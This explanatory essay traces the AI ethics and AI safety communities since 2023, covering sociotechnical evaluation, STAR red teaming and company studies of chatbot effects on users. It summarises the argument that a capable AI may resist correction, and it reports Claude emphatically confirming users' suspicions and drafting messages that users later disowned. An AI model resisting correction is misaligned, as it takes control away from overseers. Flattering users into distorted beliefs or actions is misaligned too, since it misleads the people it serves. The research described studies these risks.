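# Whether the divide between AI ethics and AI safety narrowed after 2023

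## The two communities, their quarrel in 2023, and what would count as narrowing

AI ethics and AI safety are both fields of research on the harm that artificial intelligence can do. AI ethics deals with fairness, accountability, rights and the social effects of AI systems, and includes a good deal of advocacy as well as research. AI safety aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including misuse by people, misalignment (systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and loss of control (AI acting outside anyone's control, when regaining control is hard or impossible). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names were synonyms until he joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety and learned, as he told an audience in Texas, that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024)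 repeats the remark and finds it exaggerated, though truer than he would like.

Ethics research appears mainly at two conferences that began in 2018, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). In a typical problem, a lender uses software to score loan applicants and refuses a woman from a poor postcode. An ethics researcher would ask whether the software rejects people from her district or ethnic group more often than others who repay equally well. The researcher would also ask whether the applicant can find out why she was refused, what she could change to get a different decision (which the field calls recourse), and who is responsible for a mistake.

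AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) took ethics papers from the FAccT and AIES conferences. They had to assemble the safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because much safety work comes out as preprints and blog posts.

The standard example of a safety problem is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found he could not eat. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use the story in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* to introduce the usual argument. Designers who give a system a goal may leave out something they care about. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal intact. So when the designers notice their mistake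 and try to correct it, a capable system may resist, and if it is far more intelligent than they are, they may not get another chance. Misuse does not require such a capable system. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI system for designing medicines could also generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the two fields are better divided by how likely people think AI is to slip out of control than by the long-standing split between near-term harms (ethics) and long-term harms (safety). They point out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, while problems of control may do significant damage within a decade. Safety researchers generally expect that continued development will eventually make uncontrollable agents possible, but ethics researchers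 put the chance at close to nil for the foreseeable future. The fields also differ in values, since safety work leans utilitarian and aims to protect future generations as well as people alive today, whereas ethics work gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

### The quarrel in 2023

The tension was some years old when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, brought it into the newspapers. The institute, a non-profit with the Musk Foundation among its major donors, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter combined worries from both fields, covering propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might one day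 replace humanity. Its footnotes also drew on both fields, and one cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 FAccT paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors on the risks of ever larger language models.

Three of the paper's four authors objected within days, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Margaret Mitchell said that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru and Bender criticised it on Twitter, where Bender called some of its claims "unhinged". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that short-term and long-term risks both deserved to be taken seriously, and that citing people implied only that they stood behind the sentence that cited them. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another cited researcher, is hard to place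 in either camp because she also disliked the letter but studied how present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also covered more immediate concerns, which the signed statement did not mention. In it, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, described misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, and the centre called it crucial to address harms already under way.

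By autumn the dispute had reached governments. The United Kingdom invited 27 other countries and the European Union to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and experts, among them Amnesty International and several trade union confederations, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, describes their complaint that the summit dwelt on speculative risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules, while employers were already firing people by algorithm and lenders were profiling applicants by postcode. The signatories also objected that the communities most exposed to such harms had hardly any say in the event.

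Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, took up a similar theme in London on the summit's first day. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, is that not existential for him? In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she proposed that AI safety should cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals. The governments at Bletchley accepted only part of this view. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed that fairness, bias and privacy needed attention, but their joint agenda was for the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

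### The distraction argument

Most of the criticism in 2023 rested on one argument, that focusing on future catastrophe takes attention and money away from harms happening now. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June editorial in Nature, added two reasons why it might. The first is that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to have it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that this idea lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

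Swoboda and colleagues break down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms into premises and test each one. The premises are that such talk raises hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they lobby for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. They find little support for most of them. Investment in generative AI did soar, to $25.2 billion by one count, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have dominated policy by playing risks down. Politicians also kept working on present harms. California's governor, for example, signed laws on deepfakes while vetoing a bill aimed at catastrophic risk.

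Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper's conclusion goes further than its evidence. The Californian laws show that a politician can attend to deepfakes while others talk about extinction, but nobody knows how many more such laws there would have been without that talk. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to reduce existential risk.

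Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, describes two ways that growing interest in AI safety could affect AI ethics. If the total attention and money for AI's consequences is fixed, whatever safety gains, ethics must lose. But a surge of interest in safety may also increase the total, and if enough of the increase goes to ethics, ethics ends up better off than before. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and researchers have since run experiments on it.

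Other replies from 2023 do not address the budget. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, accused the journal of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong about existential risk. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a TIME article from that August, argued that work on AI's present problems could itself help prevent extinction threats, which would make the two causes interdependent. Both replies assume that the risk is at least credible, which many critics deny. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström quotes, calls it a "ghost story". If she is right, money spent on preventing it is wasted whether or not it leaves ethics researchers short of funding.

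The safety side has said less about who gets to speak. Swoboda and colleagues correctly note that academics and civil society figures also signed the extinction statement. But the organisations that wrote to Sunak were complaining about places at a summit, and more public attention overall would not have given a trade unionist a place. There is bad feeling on both sides. Häggström finds that calls for the other camp to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethics, but Bristow and colleagues record safety advocates dismissing ethics concerns as "pet issues" or as mere arguments about status.

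### Two claims about the divide

Journalists often called the divide a "schism", and Bender objected to the word. In her July post, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, Bender (2023) argued that a schism is a break in something that was once whole, and that AI ethics and AI safety never were. She also rejected the idea that the two were sides in a debate. In the post's opening, which the news site OODA Loop reprinted, she described one group as making noise about fantasies of all-powerful machines and the other as addressing actual harms.

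One can accept her history without sharing her opinion of safety research. Bristow and colleagues trace ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. They trace safety to mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory and, in its present form, to a community that came together over existential risk. In many cases the two had never had any substantive dealings with each other. Since the fields grew up apart, narrowing would have to mean that they are closer together now than in 2023, not that they have reunited.

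Some writers hold that the divide is overstated or closing. Bristow and colleagues call the two camps a "false binary" because members of both distrust companies' commitment to responsible AI, want stronger regulation and back many of the same policy proposals. This agreement supports the claim that the divide is overstated, but it doesn't by itself show that the divide is closing, because the two camps may have agreed just as much in 2023. The case for closing rests largely on newer safety work called "sociotechnical", the approach that Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson urged the field to take in a 2023 article.

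A sociotechnical view of AI treats a system's effects as the joint product of the technology, the people who use it and the institutions around it. For example, a chatbot may answer medical questions correctly when researchers test it alone, but patients may still describe their symptoms badly or trust the wrong part of an answer, and a clinic may cut its nurses' hours because the chatbot seems adequate. Testing only the model would miss these problems. Sociotechnical safety is safety work that evaluates AI in the settings where people use it, as well as testing the model alone. Ethics researchers have long worked this way, so some people see its spread into safety as a sign of convergence.

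Others say the divide persists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a continuing struggle over attention and funding that shapes which risks governments and firms prioritize. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports that more than 80% of research collaborations are within either the safety or the ethics community.

### Four measures of narrowing

These claims can all be partly true, because they concern different things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging research problems, communities and worldviews, and they limit their own evidence to problems. The quarrel over Bletchley was about remit, meaning which risks an official body takes on. This gives four measures of narrowing: problems, communities, worldviews and remit. In the table, "societal harms" are harms to people and institutions, such as discrimination, misinformation, job loss or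 dependence on chatbots, many of which are already occurring. "Catastrophic risk" is the chance of mass death, vast economic loss or comparable damage to civilisation.

| Measure | What it tracks | What would count as narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | The problems people study | Safety researchers take up societal harms, or ethics researchers take up misuse and loss of control |
| Remits | The risks an institution or report has to cover | A body responsible for one kind of risk takes on the other as well, and keeps it |
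| Opinions | Which risks people think matter, and how much | The two communities' rankings move closer together |
| Collaboration | Who works and publishes with whom | More joint work across the line |

The divide can narrow on one measure without narrowing on another. For example, a safety conference could add a day on discrimination in hiring and invite FAccT regulars to run it. That would widen the conference's scope, but if the visitors and the alignment researchers kept to separate sessions, neither group would change its research topics, opinions or co-authors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "compartmentalized coexistence" and warn that it can give an appearance of unity with little real integration.

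## The call for sociotechnical safety and Google DeepMind's evaluation framework

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a one-page article in the journal Science, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science and technology office, argued for sociotechnical safety (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They pointed out that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from systems already in use. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models and was planning the Bletchley summit. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

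Lazar and Nelson held that purely technical work would fail against future dangers as well as present ones, which goes further than the distraction argument. Their reason, as Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, was that an AI system's risks depend on the larger social systems around it. For example, a model trained to follow its operator's instructions without fail still endangers the public if the operator profits from instructions that harm people. Later in 2023, Lazar added that setting a goal such as "safety" takes an understanding of incentives and power as well as deep technical work.

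Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, who direct a British research programme called Bridging Responsible AI Divides, gave a similar warning before the summit. The government's taskforce had announced it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". In response, Vallor and Luger described cases where technical experts working alone had got safety wrong, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in cars at much higher rates. The makers of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, failed to ensure that the devices worked on darker skin, so during the pandemic they missed dangerously low oxygen levels. Vallor and Luger also asked which technical expert could say what counts as "significant" harm, or whose values an AI system should follow.

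The examples show that leaving out other kinds of expertise can get people killed, but they support only part of the case. Car engineers already knew how to build a brake, while safety researchers worry that nobody has a way to stop an AI system more capable than its makers. Asking whose values the system should follow does not solve that problem.

### A workshop at Stanford and a research agenda

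Two weeks after Bletchley, on 16 and 17 November 2023, Lazar and others brought the two communities together at Stanford. In *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Valenzuela and Harding (2024) describe talks by AI company staff, academic safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA opened with a study of the safety community, which has its own forums, career advice, prizes and vocabulary. She thought ethics researchers could learn from how well it organises. Participants also discussed how such a close-knit group can exclude outsiders.

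Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT made the workshop's most interesting argument, because he used a safety result to reach an ethics conclusion. The result, which he proved with Simon Zhuang, is a mathematical version of the Midas story. Suppose ten things matter to someone, but a designer can measure only six and builds a system to maximize those. Under fairly mild assumptions, the system will eventually take resources from the four unmeasured things to raise the six, and it can leave the person arbitrarily badly off.

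Hadfield-Menell then replaced the ten things with ten people who each care about one of them, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. If the designer ignores four of the people, those four end up worse off than before. So anyone who accepts this standard argument for taking safety seriously also has a reason to include more people in designing AI. Some of the audience doubted how well the result fits real systems, because the proof treats the ten things as independent. If improving one also improves another, the ignored people may not be harmed.

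Researchers from two companies presented attempts to include more people in deciding how language models should behave. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind had run focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos, and their team turned the discussions into rules for a language model. The rules differed in important ways from the ones developers had written. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described inviting roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. A model that Anthropic trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on the company's own and showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

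Both projects used safety techniques to pursue a long-standing goal of ethics researchers. The audience was less sure that the projects shared any power. A leading AI developer had run the focus groups, and its researchers, not the participants, had written the rules. Several people also noticed that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups. The organisations that wrote to Rishi Sunak had made a similar complaint about Bletchley. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, one of the researchers who had disliked the pause letter, objected to the goal of alignment itself, because it assumes that humans have a single set of desires for AI to match.

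The organisers planned further events, according to the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) came out of similar conversations, most of them at a 2023 workshop of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group. Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute co-wrote it, as did Luke Thorburn, who also co-wrote the essay that called the two camps a "false binary". Its fifteen proposals include work on liability law, experiments on public deliberation, studies of AI accidents in their social setting, and research into what goes on inside a model.

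Curtis and colleagues say they chose proposals that would extend safety work with the knowledge and concerns of ethics and the social study of technology. Ideas therefore move in one direction, from ethics into safety. They also dropped proposals that didn't involve new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. This rule is sensible for a research agenda, but for people who think the main problem is how much power a few companies hold, it excludes some of the most obvious remedies.

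### Three layers of evaluation

Google DeepMind published a more practical scheme in October 2023, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). Its main idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to test each part of a system separately and treat the combined results as a test of the whole. That worked for hazardous materials and fixed procedures, but it fails when people and software can interact in many ways. The team therefore proposed evaluating AI at three layers, each including more of the context in which the system is used.

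| Layer | What evaluators study | Main methods | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its parts alone, including its outputs and training data | Benchmarks, human ratings, deliberate attempts to provoke failures | Companies that build models |
| Human interaction | People using the system, and what it does to them | Experiments, user studies, monitoring of real use | Companies that build applications |
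| Systemic impact | Effects on institutions, the economy and the environment | Pilot projects, impact assessments, forecasts | Governments and other outside bodies |

The layers have no fixed order, and different people can work on them at the same time. At each layer, evaluators choose a risk, find something measurable to stand for it, take the measurement and decide whether the result is good enough. The measure they choose often represents the risk poorly. For example, one widely used test of stereotyping counted associations between pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon".

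Misinformation is the paper's main worked example. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported it as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. Evaluators at each layer could have learned something different about such incidents.

At the capability layer, evaluators would test how easily a model produces false or misleading content. For text, they can check its answers against Wikipedia or use a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats falsehoods learned from human writing. For pictures, automated scores measure how closely the output resembles real images, although people often disagree with the scores. Such tests are fairly cheap, and evaluators can run them before release. They could show that a model draws convincing explosions, but not whether anyone would believe one. A genuine photograph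 with a false caption may fool far more people than a fabricated video of a cat scuba diving.

At the human interaction layer, researchers could show volunteers the picture, vary who appears to have posted it, and measure whether the volunteers think it is real or change their minds about anything. Experiments like these have found effects that no test of a model alone could find. For example, when a platform labels some items as fake, people may trust the unlabeled items more. But studying volunteers individually can't show what happens when newsrooms copy each other and traders react to the headlines.

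That belongs to systemic impact. Researchers can track how much synthetic content is circulating and whether trust in the news is falling. They can also compare places with different access to a system, as one team did to see how generative AI affected Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Such studies could pick up the false reports and the dip in the market. But they come late, and it is hard to show that AI caused a change in trust because many other things affect it too. Forecasts and pilot projects come earlier, but forecasts depend on assumptions about how people will use the system, and pilots depend on a small trial resembling wide use.

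Measurements that are closer to actual harm usually come later. Weidinger and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend evaluating early and repeatedly, with monitoring after release.

### What evaluators were measuring

To find out how much of this work already existed, the team gathered every evaluation it knew of that had been applied to a generative AI system by 10 October 2023. It sorted more than 200 of them by risk, type of output and layer. The great majority tested capabilities, and few covered the other two layers. Three-quarters dealt with text. Four dealt with audio and none with video.

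Even the popular topics had gaps in coverage. The collection contained 83 evaluations of what the team calls representation harms, such as stereotyping. Fourteen of these tested for bias linking occupations with two genders, and six of the fourteen tested for nothing else. Few evaluations covered age, religion, disability or social class. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) presented the findings at the ethics conference AIES in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, and called the shortage of work on people and institutions a "context gap". The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because companies test products on users but usually don't publish the results.

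The same group's next large study, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), was meant to fix two weaknesses of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Testers who can pick their own targets tend to choose familiar ones, and groups of testers are often mostly white and male, so they may miss what other people would find offensive.

In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed Google model. Each tester received randomly generated instructions with up to five parts: the rule to make the model break, how aggressively to attack, what kind of use to imitate, an instruction to pick a topic and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, such as Black women. Two other people then judged whether the model had broken the rule and explained their decisions. When an attack targeted a particular group, the judges normally belonged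 to that group. If they disagreed strongly, a third person read their reasons and gave another judgment.

Judges from the targeted group saw a violation in 45% of these conversations. The paper gives two figures for judges from outside the group, 30% in the text and 39% in a table. The higher figure is more plausible, since outsiders flagged 41% of the conversations for each rule. Most of the difference came from hate speech, where insiders flagged 50%. For stereotypes the gap was only three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Insiders often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes that outsiders did not flag, but they were no better than outsiders at provoking the model.

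The study also found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although neither race nor gender made a significant difference on its own, so testing one characteristic at a time would have missed this. The conversations focused much more on racism and gender stereotypes, as instructed, than those in earlier exercises by Anthropic and at the hacker conference DEF CON. But none of the three exercises matched the conversations that real users had complained about, which were mostly about advice, computer code and refusals to help.

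STAR belongs mainly to the capability layer, despite its attention to people. The 2023 framework places red teaming there because red teaming tests what a model will produce under adversarial prompting. The study improved how Google tests for discrimination and showed that a safety result can depend on who judges the outputs. It did not measure the model's effects on ordinary users, or on a society in which millions of people use it.

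### The upper layers in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have since used the three layers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), for example, uses them to discuss how language researchers should treat disagreement between the people who label their data. Red-teaming practice has changed more slowly. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes most red teaming of generative AI as giving people access to a system and having them type prompts until it misbehaves. The report recommends that red teams also examine the organisation that built the model and the society that will use it, as they often do in other industries. Research on red teaming has also broadened. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) appeared at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, and includes work that Wan did as an intern at IBM.

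Progress has been clearest at the human interaction layer, partly because AI companies have begun to study how live chatbots affect their users. However, *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) lists weak validity among the faults of existing tests, meaning that they often don't measure what they are supposed to. It recommends building tests around realistic interactions and measuring the effect on the person. *Critical human-AI use scenarios and interaction modes for societal impact evaluations* acknowledges that even a good study of individuals may reveal little about effects on society. For example, a chatbot that slightly weakens each student's writing could change what universities teach, or universities could adapt and make the effect disappear.

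At the systemic layer, much of the evidence still consists of records of past failures. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have. They coded each for the harm to the individual, the harm to the wider population and the main failure. Defects in the model were less often the main failure than misuse, poor governance or a system unsuited to its setting.

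Two cases show what testers miss when they look only at a model's outputs. In one, a fourteen-year-old boy spent months in a relationship with a companion chatbot before he died by suicide. Such a relationship could be dangerous even if no single message broke a safety rule. In the other, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The detector made an ordinary error, but the school's procedure let that error lead to an armed response without anyone checking first.

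The overall pattern is less certain than the individual cases. Two people coding the same incidents agreed only moderately about what had failed, so Jiao and colleagues treat those results as provisional. Relying on news reports may also bias them, since a journalist can find out what a school did much more easily than what was wrong inside a model. The study does measure harm in the world, but only after it has happened and from outside the companies, and it does not establish how common such harm is among all children who use AI.

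### Whether the framework brought the communities closer

Weidinger and colleagues wrote that ethical and safety risks had long belonged to separate research communities, and that generative AI was now "forcing a collapse of these epistemological silos". Besides hoping for better tests, they thought their approach could help the two communities coordinate their work, because it could accommodate the risks that both cared about.

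The framework's list of risks has six main headings, which cover discrimination, misinformation, privacy and dangerous information, malicious use, threats to people's autonomy, and economic and environmental damage. It includes some of safety researchers' concerns, namely cyberattacks, weapons and instructions for making biological hazards, but very little about loss of control. The definition of harm to autonomy mentions AI "circumventing meaningful human control", but the specific harms under that heading are manipulation, overreliance, and the use of people's likenesses or work without consent. The list has no separate entry for a system that resists correction, the central fear in the usual argument for existential risk.

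One could add an entry for loss of control, but the framework's layers would fit it awkwardly. Researchers can learn about discrimination by observing how a lender's software affects applicants, and the lender can then change the software. If a loss of control were irreversible, nobody could measure its systemic impact and use the findings to prevent another. Researchers would have to rely on forecasts, simulations and tests of the model, and safety researchers were already running such tests.

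It is also hard to say which community had moved. All thirteen people who wrote the framework worked at Google DeepMind. They thanked outsiders for feedback, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist known for his work on algorithmic fairness, but giving feedback on a company's framework is different from deciding what it should cover. But several of the thirteen already belonged to the ethics research community. Weidinger co-wrote a 2021 paper on the "ethical and social risks" of language models with Abeba Birhane, a prominent critic of the data that companies train AI on, and Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, among others. A shorter version appeared at the ethics conference FAccT in 2022.

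That paper is good evidence that people from both sides could work together. But it came out before the quarrel of 2023, so it better supports the view that the divide was overstated than the view that it has since narrowed. It also suggests that the framework may be less of a shift than it looks. Between 2021 and 2023 the group's label changed from "ethical and social risks" to "safety", but its subjects changed less. Some of what looks like safety research moving towards ethics may therefore be ethics research under a new name. The new name could still matter inside a company, if work called safety gets more money and executives take it more seriously.

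Google DeepMind has said that earlier research on risks, including work by Weidinger and colleagues, helped it decide what to evaluate before it launched its Gemini models. The research therefore influenced testing, but there is little evidence that the results of such tests changed a release. Weidinger and colleagues insist that evaluation needs "real consequences" and that companies should be ready to delay or suspend a system, but they give no example of a company doing so because of a result at the upper two layers of their framework. The main account of STAR doesn't report any change to the model it tested either.

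At Stanford, someone asked Irene Solaiman, then working on social impact evaluations at the AI company Hugging Face, how such evaluations could have force. She said it depends on the subject, and a finding that a model might promote terrorism would carry more weight. If she is right, combining both communities' concerns in one framework doesn't give them equal force. The division of labour adds to the imbalance. When it announced the framework, Google DeepMind (2023) gave model developers the most responsibility for testing capabilities and outside parties the most responsibility for evaluating systemic impact. Outside parties don't decide when a company releases a model, and much of their evidence can arrive only after the release.

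Another objection is that it is unclear what "sociotechnical safety" commits a person to. In STAR it mostly means choosing testers and judges carefully. In the research agenda it ranges from liability law to the inner workings of models, and for Lazar it involves incentives and power. A company could change how it picks testers and judges without addressing incentives or power. The word "safety" is similarly unclear. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* complains that it has become an umbrella term for nearly every drawback of automation, even which ethnicities an image generator depicts, and warns that conservatives may come to hear it as "woke AI".

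Some people on the ethics side dislike the term for a different reason. The research institute Data & Society has published a reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, with Lazar and Nelson at the top, but its policy director, Chen, was warier. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) observed that even Kamala Harris's speech about the full spectrum of risk, which many critics of the summit had applauded, tied policy firmly to "safe AI".

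Other researchers accept the sociotechnical approach but reject the concerns about future dangers that it was supposed to include. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use the same safety engineering as Google DeepMind's framework, and Smart works at Google Research. They draw on the Challenger explosion and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX to argue that disasters grow out of rushed work, bad incentives and organisations that don't want to hear bad news. They refuse to discuss risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself or from hypothetical future inventions, and they count alignment among the technical fixes that miss the point. Lazar and Nelson had offered the sociotechnical approach three years earlier as a way to limit both present and future dangers, but Kroll and colleagues use it to argue that researchers should stop framing the problem that way.

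## Company studies of how chatbots affect their users

The largest studies of how people interact with chatbots have come from AI companies, which can see how millions of people use their products. Anthropic and OpenAI now cover users in distress and dangerous hacking abilities in the same documents, so in that sense they already treat harm to present users as a safety matter. It is less clear how much the results affect the companies' decisions.

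### Gradual disempowerment in ordinary chats

Some people who study catastrophic risk worry less about a machine seizing control than about humans slowly losing influence. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment". They argued that as AI outcompetes people at work and in making culture, the economy and culture will depend less on people, which will make it harder for people to keep them in line with human values. Two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later joined Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic to look for a smaller, measurable version of the problem.

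In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they believe false things about their situation, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, if a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, a chatbot might tell her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

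Chatbots' effects on their users could lead to catastrophe through the work people do with AI. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If the humans in those teams have handed over their judgment to AI, and the teams win anyway because they are faster, more of the work that matters to society will drift away from human values.

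This connection is fairly loose, and the team accepts that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without situational disempowerment. An illustrator who loses her job to an image generator has lost influence, but her loss would not appear in any chat log. A low rate of situational disempowerment in conversations should therefore not reassure anyone who fears gradual disempowerment.

Researchers can rarely tell someone's real values from a transcript, so the team mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest for distortion of beliefs, value judgments and actions, each as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation counted as severe for beliefs if, for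 example, Claude confirmed a delusion. Software then grouped and summarised the results so researchers could see patterns without reading people's messages.

About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, which the team considers a conservative figure for a large chatbot, that would be 76,000 conversations. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

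Claude seldom invented the false belief. More often, a user asked whether a suspicion was crazy, Claude agreed emphatically ("CONFIRMED"), and the suspicion grew. Other users had Claude write messages to partners or relatives, sent them, and later told Claude "it wasn't me". The team found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted action in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot, and most of those who adopted a false belief still held it.

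In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This matters because companies use human preferences to train chatbots. A preference model predicts which answers people will prefer and is used to reward a chatbot for giving them. The team tested one on 360 invented prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so ordinary preference training may not reduce the problem.

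Moderate or severe potential became more common among the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The team could not tell whether the model caused the increase, because the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

The measurements are rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level on the four-level scale separates moderate from severe. The study also covers only one company's chatbot, and because it treats each conversation separately, it cannot show how months of use affect a person.

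### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI had started a year earlier with a more familiar worry, that chatbots would make people lonely or dependent on them. In spring 2025, it published two linked studies with the MIT Media Lab, an analysis of ordinary use and a randomised trial.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues, such as expressing affection or seeking support. They also collected 4,076 survey responses and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. For most cues, most of these heavy users showed the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of these users, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people, so an average across all users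 would hide the people most likely to be at risk.

Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives had changed them. The trial was meant to help answer that question. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished.

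By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as the holidays.

People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. The associations were small, with a coefficient of 0.03 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and 0.10 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers randomised voice and topic, but not how long people used ChatGPT. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad month could still have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat.

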